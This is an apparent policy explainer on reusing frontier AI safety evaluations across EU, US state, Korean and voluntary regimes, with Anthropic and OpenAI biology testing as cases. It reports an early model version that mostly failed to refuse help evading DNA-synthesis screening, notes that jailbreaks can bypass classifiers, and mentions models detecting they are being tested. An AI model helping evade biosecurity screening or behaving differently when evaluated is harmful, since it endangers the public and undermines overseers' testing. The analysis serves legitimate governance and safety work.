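# Using one AI safety evaluation to satisfy several legal and voluntary regimes

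## What it means to reuse a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation is a structured test, with a documented method and result, of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can get it to do. Developers of the most capable models run these tests before release, and a growing number of authorities want to see the evidence. A developer reuses an evaluation when it offers evidence gathered for one regime (a set of legal or voluntary rules) to meet a requirement of another.

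In September 2026, the American developer Anthropic had one such piece of evidence, a score of 0.58 for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test is a set of multiple-choice questions about viruses, with images, on which human experts averaged 0.221. Both figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic keeps a single compliance framework for the regimes that apply to it, including California's frontier AI law and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act.

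Other authorities are likely to ask for the same kind of evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, say California's law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, and they expect many governments to want confidence in a model's testing before they allow its deployment. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. Governments agree less on what a developer would have to show. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that they tend to name evaluation mechanisms but differ on stating thresholds. Some of them would have no threshold of their own to compare with the 0.58.

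### Kinds of evaluation

The virology test is an automated benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that a program scores. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they often have weak external validity, meaning that their results may not hold in real use. Another of Anthropic's benchmarks asks the model to design DNA fragments that would assemble into dangerous viruses and evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic intends to drop this test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically.

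In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what it gives them. Anthropic's reviewers rated uplift, or added ability, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Of the three chemistry experts, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a 0. With panels this small, the choice of experts may affect the scores as much as the model does.

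A human uplift study measures the same thing by comparing people with and without access to a model. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute recorded no such trial at the six other developers it looked at, which suggests that few had been funded by mid-2025.

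In agent tasks, the model uses tools over many steps. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks of this kind, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. These results depend heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing power or fine-tuning that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. In one RNA design task, the model was limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the small units of text that models process). *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of the biology and chemistry findings, estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so the result may understate what the model can do.

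Finally, safeguard tests concern the protections around a model. Testers try to get past the classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges, and count how often the classifiers block harmless work. Both errors matter in biology because beneficial and harmful uses are often hard to tell apart, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains. The result applies to one configuration of the model. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.1 to the general public as Claude Fable 5.1, with the same weights but stricter safeguards, so a safeguard test of one version is poor evidence about the other.

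### Five things that can pass between authorities

A foreign authority that receives Anthropic's virology result could accept the raw results, the test method, the trustworthiness of the tester, the risk judgement, or the legal finding of compliance. These are listed roughly from least to most commitment, and the authority can stop at any point.

When the authority accepts the raw results, it accepts only that this model scored 0.58 on this occasion. It may still think that multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to whether someone could make a weapon.

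Accepting the method means agreeing that the questions, the version of the model, the elicitation and the scoring were right for the purpose. Small choices in the method can change which models cross a threshold. For example, Anthropic updated its version of the virology test so that newer models could use their extended thinking settings. Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, scored 0.56 on the old version and 0.59 on the updated one, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the updated one. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful, which seems fair when every score is more than twice the expert average. But a regulator with a threshold of 0.57 would have flagged only Opus 5 on the old version and only Mythos 5 on the updated one.

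Reuse also depends on trust in the tester. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, and an authority might approve of the virology test but still want somebody else to administer it. Older industries handle this through accreditation, a formal finding by an authorised body that a laboratory or auditor is competent to do a stated kind of work. OECD's *Examples of mutual recognition agreements hosted by international organisations* describes how accreditation bodies that have signed the arrangement of ILAC, their international association for laboratories, agree to accept results from each other's accredited organisations. AI has few comparable arrangements. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best third-party assessments of AI lack features that are standard elsewhere, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. *Frontier AI Safety and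 Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI governance, credits countries for having an accreditation body in the ILAC arrangement or its sister arrangement, the IAF's. That indicates general competence in accreditation, but a country could earn the credit without having a laboratory able to test a frontier model.

The risk judgement is the decision, based on test results and other facts, about whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic made two such judgements about Mythos 5.1. It treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, though it is not fully confident of this, and it believes its safeguards keep the resulting risk low. It also concluded that the model cannot replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop novel weapons. No single score settles this second question, and Anthropic relied heavily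 on experts' reports of the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

Outside readers accepted that conclusion but criticized how it was reached. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of the higher threshold, but objects that the finding may rest on fewer than ten experts and that no third party checked it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also agreed with Anthropic's judgement about the successor model, but asked what higher number would have crossed the threshold. If nobody has fixed that number in advance, a second authority has no rule to adopt and can only accept someone else's conclusion.

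The same evidence can also lead to different decisions depending on the burden of proof. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it turned on stricter protections as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. An authority that required positive evidence of danger before acting could have left the protections off after seeing the same test results.

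The last element is the legal finding of compliance, the decision that a developer has met the requirements of a particular law. Much of this decision doesn't depend on the test. Signatories of the EU Code must also produce a safety framework, write model reports and report serious incidents on fixed timelines (Christoph, 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*). A developer could assess a model's biological risks correctly and still be in breach because it filed a report late. A developer could also comply with a disclosure law even though another government considers its model too dangerous to release.

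### Forms of recognition

In trade law, one way for an authority to rely on another is mutual recognition, in which authorities agree to accept specified results, certificates or inspections from each other's territory. For example, a Canadian laboratory tests a hairdryer made in Canada for sale in Europe against European safety rules, which remain unchanged, and European authorities accept the laboratory's report instead of ordering a second test.

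Equivalence goes further. One authority finds that another's rules achieve the same end as its own, and so accepts compliance with those rules as enough. For example, one country might fight salmonella by requiring farmers to wash and chill their eggs, and another by requiring them to vaccinate their hens. If the first country decides that vaccination protects people equally well, a farmer who vaccinates can sell unwashed eggs there.

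A harmonised standard is a technical specification that several countries adopt. In EU law the term more narrowly means a standard that a European standards body writes, at the European Commission's request, to fill in the detail of a law. For example, the law might require that a toy not choke a small child, and the standard would give the dimensions of the cylinder that testers use to decide whether a part is too small.

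A product that meets such a standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. If a bicycle helmet passes the standard impact test, its maker does not have to prove separately that it protects a head, and an inspector who doubts it has to show that it doesn't. Howell and Ifayemi point out in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* that the EU AI Act provides for harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Until those standards exist, the Code fills the gap.

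These forms transfer different things. In the hairdryer case, Europe accepts a test result and trusts the tester, but still decides how safe is safe enough. In the egg case, the importing country gives up much of that decision. A harmonised standard mainly sets the method, and sometimes a pass mark, and the presumption of conformity then links a pass to a legal finding. An agreement's name can obscure these differences. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from a forum of consumer groups, uses "mutual recognition" both for accepting test reports and for accepting whole regulations. UNECE (2002), the UN's economic commission for Europe, distinguished the two and called an agreement built on equivalent standards and procedures an "MRA plus".

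### The case for reuse and the case against

Advocates of reuse first point to lower costs. ECIPE (2022), a trade policy think tank, argues that recognition agreements can cut unnecessary certification costs while leaving regulators free to do their jobs. Christoph applies the argument to AI, noting that without a common report format, a compliance team may have to prepare five different packages about one model. The savings should be largest for red-teaming and uplift studies, which take weeks of expert time, and smallest for benchmarks that anyone with access can rerun.

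Qualified evaluators and pre-release access to models are also scarce. According to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the US government asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, then reversed itself. If an authority loses access in this way, it may have only another body's results to rely on.

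The remaining argument in favour is that shared methods would make results comparable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) attributes the difficulty of verifying or reproducing safety evidence to a lack of standard methods. Christoph proposes a modest remedy in which every report would state the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation, the statistics and the hazards covered. Regulators in Tokyo or Canberra, for example, could then share results and methods but still judge the risk against their own thresholds. This assumes that sound methods exist, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed American federal framework, said that the methodologies for severe-risk evaluations did not yet exist.

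Critics of reuse reply that authorities ask different legal questions. The EU Act covers "systemic risk", a wide category of large-scale harms, whereas the American state laws cover "catastrophic risk", which they define by the deaths, injuries or property damage from one incident. The virology score is relevant to both, but other tests may be relevant to only one. Jurisdictions also differ in how much evidence they want and how much assurance they expect it to provide.

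A second worry is that if ten authorities rely on one evaluation, they all inherit its mistakes. An RNA task that gave the model too little computing power would mislead them all in the same direction. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises a harder version of the problem. Some models detect that they are being tested, and a developer may see how they behave both in tests and in ordinary use, while regulators see only the test record. Christoph grants that varied methods can catch risks that a single framework would miss, but answers that a common reporting format still leaves room for variety. That is true only if somebody pays for the other tests, and much of the saving from reuse comes from not running them.

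Developers may also choose the easiest tester. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, hope that consistent rules will prevent this kind of "venue shopping", and where the rules are consistent they may be right. Recognition without consistent rules could encourage it. If every authority must accept a report from any recognised tester, a developer has a reason to hire the most lenient one, and a strict authority can no longer rely on its own standards for protection. Howell and Ifayemi, who favour aligned rules, warn against settling on the lowest common denominator for a similar reason.

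## One frontier model under European, American and voluntary rules

OpenAI began selling its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. OpenAI rated the model High for biological and chemical capabilities, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. In the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety rulebook, High means a model could meaningfully help people with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. The top rating, Critical, covers help with creating dangerous new threats.

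Many authorities are interested in the evidence behind that rating. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. South Korea also has its own AI law. OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 and has answered the G7's questionnaire for AI developers.

### The biology evidence

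Part of the evidence came from SecureBio, an outside non-profit that studies biological risks. It tested the model before release and described the work in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Its testers received several versions of the same underlying model. One lacked the biology classifiers, an unreleased "railfree" version had no biological safeguards at all, and others had the full safeguards that ordinary customers would get.

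Without classifiers, the model answered about 61% of the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test correctly, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. It scored about the same on a newer version of the test that makes shortcuts harder, so clues in the wording of the questions probably explain little of the result. It did slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on a test about human pathogens, but worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised biology. SecureBio also tested whether an agent could get dangerous genetic sequences past the screening software of DNA-synthesis companies. The railfree version scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for its predecessor.

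The most consequential finding was that the first Astra version SecureBio tried without classifiers refused only 2.1% of requests in the screening task. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request even without classifiers, because they were trained to. After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI supplied an updated version that also refused them all. Customers with the ordinary safeguards would have been refused with either version, but SecureBio points out that a jailbreak can get around classifiers and that OpenAI may disable them for trusted users.

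OpenAI also ran its own tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the description of one called Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. Seven academics contributed 21 unpublished experimental results to it. In another exploratory test, the firm Sequitur Research had the model modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to check the work.

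### What the European Code demands

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can exempt a model above that threshold or designate one below it as posing systemic risk. Independent experts, whose chairs included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help developers meet the Act's requirements. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance, and a company that declines to sign it, as Meta did, must show compliance another way.

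Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For biology, the main questions are whether the model makes an attack significantly easier for malicious actors or significantly increases the harm they could do. The Code also covers accidents and sets no minimum number of deaths.

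OpenAI's virology score is used early in this process. A signatory first writes attack scenarios, then tests the model, works out how the model's abilities could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. It compares the result with risk tiers it has defined in advance, which must be measurable and include at least one the model has not reached. OpenAI's High and Critical ratings resemble such tiers. The signatory must also leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation, and it may release the model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

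The developer makes that risk judgement but must justify it in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must also describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and it is due by the day of release. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report that already contains the justification. For its most capable models, the developer must normally update the report at least every six months.

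### What the American state laws demand

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report summarising their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

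For biology, the law covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will give expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon, and so materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form. The virology score is useful evidence about expert-level help, but not about most of the definition's other parts. An attack that injured forty people would fall below California's casualty threshold, while the Code sets no casualty number. A developer using the 61% score under both would therefore need a different argument for each.

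SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it approaches thresholds, safeguards and the use of third parties, but it doesn't prescribe a virology test or any other specific test. If OpenAI commits to a particular test in its framework and then skips it, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Omitting a test that OpenAI never committed to would not by itself break the law. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

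New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to keep enough detail about their tests for a third party to repeat them. The law as amended in March 2026 largely follows California's SB 53, but it requires a more detailed framework and allows 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days.

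Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, uses the same thresholds and risks as California's law and the same 72-hour limit as New York's. It also requires an annual independent audit. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

### Voluntary commitments and South Korea

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Their assessments should consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". The companies choose the thresholds and the tests. No authority can fine a company for breaking these promises,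 but California can fine a large developer for violating its own published framework, often the same document it wrote to meet the Seoul commitments.

The G7's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework to go with it. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks, test models and manage security, and the OECD publishes the answers. The answers describe a company's practices as a whole. OpenAI could mention its virology testing as an example in its answers, but readers could not tell from them whether Astra itself is safe.

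South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, does add duties for operators of very large AI systems. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a process for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The implementing decree sets the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives and rights. A flagship model of late 2026 may well be covered. Even if it is, the Act does not specify a biology test, so OpenAI could reuse its existing results and focus on the Korean filing.

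The table compares the regimes as they apply to a large developer.

| Regime | Compute threshold | Risks covered | What to test | Who tests | Who sees the result | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code (EU) | 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; manipulation; other systemic risks the developer identifies | Abilities, tendencies and effects relevant to each risk; safeguards | Developer and, with exceptions, independent external evaluators | AI Office, almost always unredacted; public summary where necessary | Before release; report updates at least every six months for top models, with exceptions |
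| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ operations | CBRN weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes, or loss of control, above a casualty or damage threshold | Whatever the developer's framework provides for | Developer; must disclose third parties' involvement | Public, in summary | Report at or before release; in force since January 2026 |
| RAISE (New York) | As California | As California | As California, under a more detailed framework | As California | Public, in summary | Report at or before release; from January 2027 |
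| SB 315 (Illinois) | As California | As California | As California | As California; an outside auditor checks compliance | Public, in summary; the state also gets the redacted audit | Report at or before release; law from January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Seoul commitments | None | Severe risks, under thresholds the company sets | Whatever the company judges necessary | Company; outsiders as appropriate | Public; trusted bodies may get more detail | Throughout the model's life, including before release |
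| Hiroshima reporting framework | None | Broad risks of advanced AI | No set test; company describes its practices | Company | Public, through the OECD | Periodic |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | 10²⁶ operations, plus other conditions | Risks to safety and rights | No set test; risk assessment throughout the system's life | Operator | Ministry of Science and ICT | Throughout the system's life; in force since January 2026 |

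### The clauses that permit reuse

California has the simplest reuse rule. Under SB 53, a developer can meet the disclosure requirement by putting the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". OpenAI published its card on the day of release, which meets the deadline. It doesn't need a second biology report for California if the card includes the required summaries and some routine facts, such as the languages the model supports and a way to contact the company.

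The definition of deployment excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation. OpenAI could therefore let SecureBio work on Astra for three weeks before release without first publishing the transparency report.

The clause in SB 53 saves paperwork because California accepts the format of a document that the developer would have published anyway. Even if SecureBio's method were poor, the same card could satisfy the disclosure rule, as long as it described the assessments honestly.

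The Code's several passages on reuse allow less than they may appear to. A signatory carrying out a full risk assessment need not duplicate parts of the model's previous assessments that "are still appropriate". If OpenAI added a tool to Astra that had nothing to do with biology, it could keep the virology score and assess only what had changed. If the tool instead let Astra operate laboratory equipment, the old score would still be correct but no longer sufficient. A separate rule lets a signatory do less work on a model that is as safe as an earlier one.

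Another passage lets signatories refer to material they have already sent to the AI Office, but material sent only to California or Seoul does not qualify. This is a small obstacle in practice, because a developer can submit its Model Report through a public link. OpenAI could therefore send the AI Office its system card and add a confidential annex with whatever is missing.

The passage on international standards is more tentative. According to the recitals, the opening statements that guide how to read the Code, signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that those standards cover the Code's provisions. A standard for running virology benchmarks could one day settle many arguments about method, but under the Code the developer would still make the initial risk judgement.

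None of these passages prevents a developer from designing one test for all the regimes from the start. The Code regulates the quality of an evaluation, whichever law first prompted it. OpenAI could run its biology tests to the Code's standard, summarize them in the system card for California and the other states, and use the same results in Korea. But a test designed only to satisfy California's rules may be too weak for the Code.

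### Whether a federal rule can replace California's

SB 53 also contains an equivalence clause. Its text does not support the conclusion that a federal safety evaluation would satisfy California's requirements, although readers could easily take it that way.

Section 22757.13(h) allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it meets two conditions. Its requirements for critical safety incident reporting must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The second condition probably encourages the broader reading, but a federal testing rule without incident reporting requirements would not meet the first.

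Under subsection (i), a developer that declares its intention to follow the designated federal rule counts as complying with "this section", which means section 22757.13. A separate section, 22757.12, contains the duties to publish a framework and a transparency report, and to send summaries of risk assessments about the developer's internal use of its models to the state. Equivalence therefore covers only incident reporting, and OpenAI would still have to publish its biology assessments.

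The choice also has a drawback, because once a developer has opted for the federal rule, breaking that rule violates California law. If the federal rule later becomes too weak to qualify, the Office must revoke the designation. The clause has no effect until the Office adopts a regulation that names a specific federal document. When California enacted the clause in September 2025, no federal law required frontier developers to report such incidents, so the Office had no obvious document to name.

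The scope may be narrow because incident-reporting rules are fairly easy to compare. A 72-hour deadline, for example, is stricter than a 15-day one. It is much harder to decide whether a federal red-teaming exercise is "substantially equivalent" to a virology benchmark and an uplift study, particularly when California has not specified either. Elsewhere, SB 53 makes its duties additional to those under other laws, so complying with another government's evaluation rules gives no general exemption.

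### Where the same result falls short

SecureBio's test would exceed California's requirements, but under the Code it would be one part of a larger body of evidence. The Code expects evaluations to have internal validity (the result is accurate within the test) and reproducibility (others could obtain a consistent result), as well as external validity.

The virology score has good internal validity because SecureBio ran the benchmark at least ten times and confirmed the result on the version that resists shortcuts. Its external validity is weaker, as is common with benchmarks. Bio-Probe used unpublished experimental results, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But there were only 21 results, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the test while the data stay private. A developer can reasonably use both tests, and the Code asks for a range of evidence that suits the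 risk.

The rules differ more on elicitation. A signatory must bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. If the scenario involves a group that can fine-tune or jailbreak a model, testing only the public product would understate the danger. SecureBio's access to the railfree version helps meet this requirement, as do OpenAI's suggestions for getting the best performance from the model. California has no comparable minimum, so a developer whose framework provided only for tests of the public product could meet the disclosure rule by running those tests and summarising them accurately.

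The Code also requires the Model Report to show how much the safeguards contribute, by comparing the risk with them in place to the risk from a fully elicited model. The 61% figure is not enough for this comparison because SecureBio left refused questions out of the calculation. That is sensible for measuring what the model knows, but it does not show how much help a customer could get. The refusal tests supply some of the missing information.

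Those tests also show why the AI Office asks for more than scores. In some cases, the early version of Astra swapped the dangerous genetic sequence for a harmless one, then kept helping with ways to evade screening. A percentage would not show whether that was a partial refusal or instructions that someone could apply to the dangerous sequence. The Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for many more. Five samples might miss a rare behaviour, but the Office could use them to check the scoring.

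The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods, including time to design or adapt the tests, run them, and analyse the results. SecureBio had 15 weekdays from the start of its access to its final report, counting both the first and last day, and had the updated versions for only the last six. This does not prove a breach, because 20 days is an example, SecureBio already had many of its tests, and OpenAI's own staff may have had longer. But if the AI Office asked whether the time was adequate, OpenAI would need to do more than show that an outside group had tested the model.

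The schedule also left little time to act on late findings. SecureBio sent its interim report four days after access began, early enough for OpenAI to change a safeguard. It delivered its final report on a Friday, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. If the last round of tests had found a similar problem, OpenAI would have had one working day to fix it or delay the launch.

The Code normally requires external testing. A signatory can go without it if the model is sufficiently similar to a safe earlier one, or if the signatory searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. If it could not find one, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The evaluators must be independent of the developer, know the field, and have adequate security. California requires a large developer to disclose the extent of third-party involvement,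 and the developer could report that there was none if its framework allowed that.

After release, the Code requires the developer to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. SecureBio's November result could therefore be the first of several. SB 53 requires a new transparency report only when the developer deploys a new model or a substantially modified one.

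The authorities also see different amounts of detail. A developer can redact its California documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must explain the redactions where it can and keep the full text for five years. Redaction is useful in biology, where a detailed account of a successful test could help an attacker. The AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted unless a national security law requires otherwise. If the American government classified part of a biology evaluation, OpenAI might have to withhold that part from the AI Office, even if it was the most informative result.

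California's deference to developers also makes results hard to compare. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a rival model eight days before Astra's release. According to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic had given people 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody can convert those estimates into scores on SecureBio's benchmarks. A disclosure law can accommodate both methods, but it does little to help readers judge which model is more dangerous.

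The European and Californian rules can reinforce each other. Suppose OpenAI wrote one framework for both and promised in it to conduct every biology evaluation to the European Code's standard. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so failing to meet that standard could lead to a Californian penalty. This is good for anyone who wants consistent rules, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep two frameworks or to make the public one vague.

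### Why the Illinois audit checks procedure

An annual audit by an independent third party might remedy some of these weaknesses. Illinois requires the auditor to be competent in frontier model safety, to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and to have no financial interest in the developer. The developer cannot tie the fee to the findings. It must provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit, though it may require precautions such as having the auditor read sensitive documents on its premises.

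Under SB 315, the auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and audits. The auditor must also explain any material departures, recommend corrections and assess the company's internal controls. That section does not direct the auditor to test a model or decide whether its risks are acceptable.

Suppose that OpenAI's framework required a virology test before Astra's release, and a review by senior staff if Astra beat the experts. An auditor would ask for the test record, the minutes of the review, and the published summary. If all three were in order, OpenAI would pass. The auditor would not have to consider whether the test was too easy, or whether a model that scores 61% on it should be on sale. OpenAI could therefore get a favourable audit by faithfully following a weak framework, while a company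 with a much stricter framework might look worse because it missed one of its own deadlines.

This sort of audit is still useful. The early problem with Astra's refusals became known because an evaluator reported it and OpenAI responded. An auditor could check whether the company handles such reports reliably, including those that never become public. Checking procedure also requires fewer scarce skills than retesting every model, and it doesn't require an accounting-style auditor to settle open scientific questions.

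The audit may be easier to reuse than the evaluations. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. California's Attorney General could also read that copy, and it could help to prove a violation of SB 53 if it showed that the company had ignored its own framework. The AI Office could use the same report as evidence about a company's internal controls, but would still need the biology results to judge the model.

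Illinois's first audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, more than a year after Astra's release. By then the company will probably be selling newer models. An audit of how it runs its evaluations may stay relevant longer than any one model's virology score.

### Enforcement in Europe and preemption in the United States

The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could not enforce them with penalties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation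 in California.

The power to test matters more for reuse than the fines do. If the Office doubts SecureBio's result, it can ask for the transcripts and, if those don't resolve the doubt, have the model tested again. Without these powers, it would have to either accept the result or reject the whole Model Report. An authority that can retest a model can accept other people's results more readily. The Office still has to find people able to run a demanding biology evaluation, and they may be the same few experts the developers use.

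In the United States, the larger uncertainty is whether the state laws will survive. Federal law can preempt, or override, state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply to the extent that it is preempted. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for proposed legislation for a national framework that would override conflicting state laws, and directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to start a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

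The effect of a federal law on the biology evidence would depend on what it put in place of the state rules. If it required a similar public report, OpenAI could submit nearly the same system card and would have to satisfy one American regime instead of several. If it required particular tests, it would go further than any of the three state laws, and Congress would have to address the Institute for Security and Technology's objection that the methods for severe-risk evaluations do not yet exist.

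Congress could also override the state laws and put little in their place. OpenAI could then drop the virology test from its framework without breaking an American frontier AI law, although its Seoul promises would remain. It would still need strong biology evidence to satisfy the Code. The AI Office would have the full results, while American officials might have only what the company chose to publish.

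## Letting a test of one model stand for another

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. If each release needed a full round of outside biology tests, the few qualified evaluators would have little time for other developers. Under the EU's Code, a developer can skip part of the work when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

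The rule also suits developers that release large and small versions of a model together. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic training its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models at the same time. If the developer can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, fully testing Sonnet as well would probably reveal little.

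METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included a section on such models in its template safety framework for companies. An earlier version called them "safely derived models", which suggests that one model descends from the other. The final Code does not require that, so a developer may compare two models that it trained separately.

### How the comparison works

The developer first chooses a safe reference model for each systemic risk, so one model might serve as the reference for biology but not for cyberattacks. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the reference must normally have gone through the full risk assessment, the developer must have found its risk acceptable, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. A model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve without meeting these conditions. Claude Opus 4, released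 in May 2025, would be eligible, but it is probably now too weak to be a useful reference for anything but small models.

The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. Under the Code, a developer is presumed to know enough about its own models, and about another company's model if it has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

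The new model then has to meet three conditions. Under one of them, the developer must look for risks again and foresee no materially different way the new model could cause the harm. A small model that runs on a laptop might fail this condition, because an attacker could use it where no company can monitor it.

The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks can be lightweight but must be at least state of the art. The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk. To use the rule for GPT-6.2 Astra's biology risk, for example, OpenAI would have to explain why the model's slight gain on SecureBio's human pathogen test did not matter.

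The last condition is that no known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. A Sonnet model with the same scores as Opus would fail this condition if the developer had removed its biology classifier. When judging the scores and these other differences, the developer must leave "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information.

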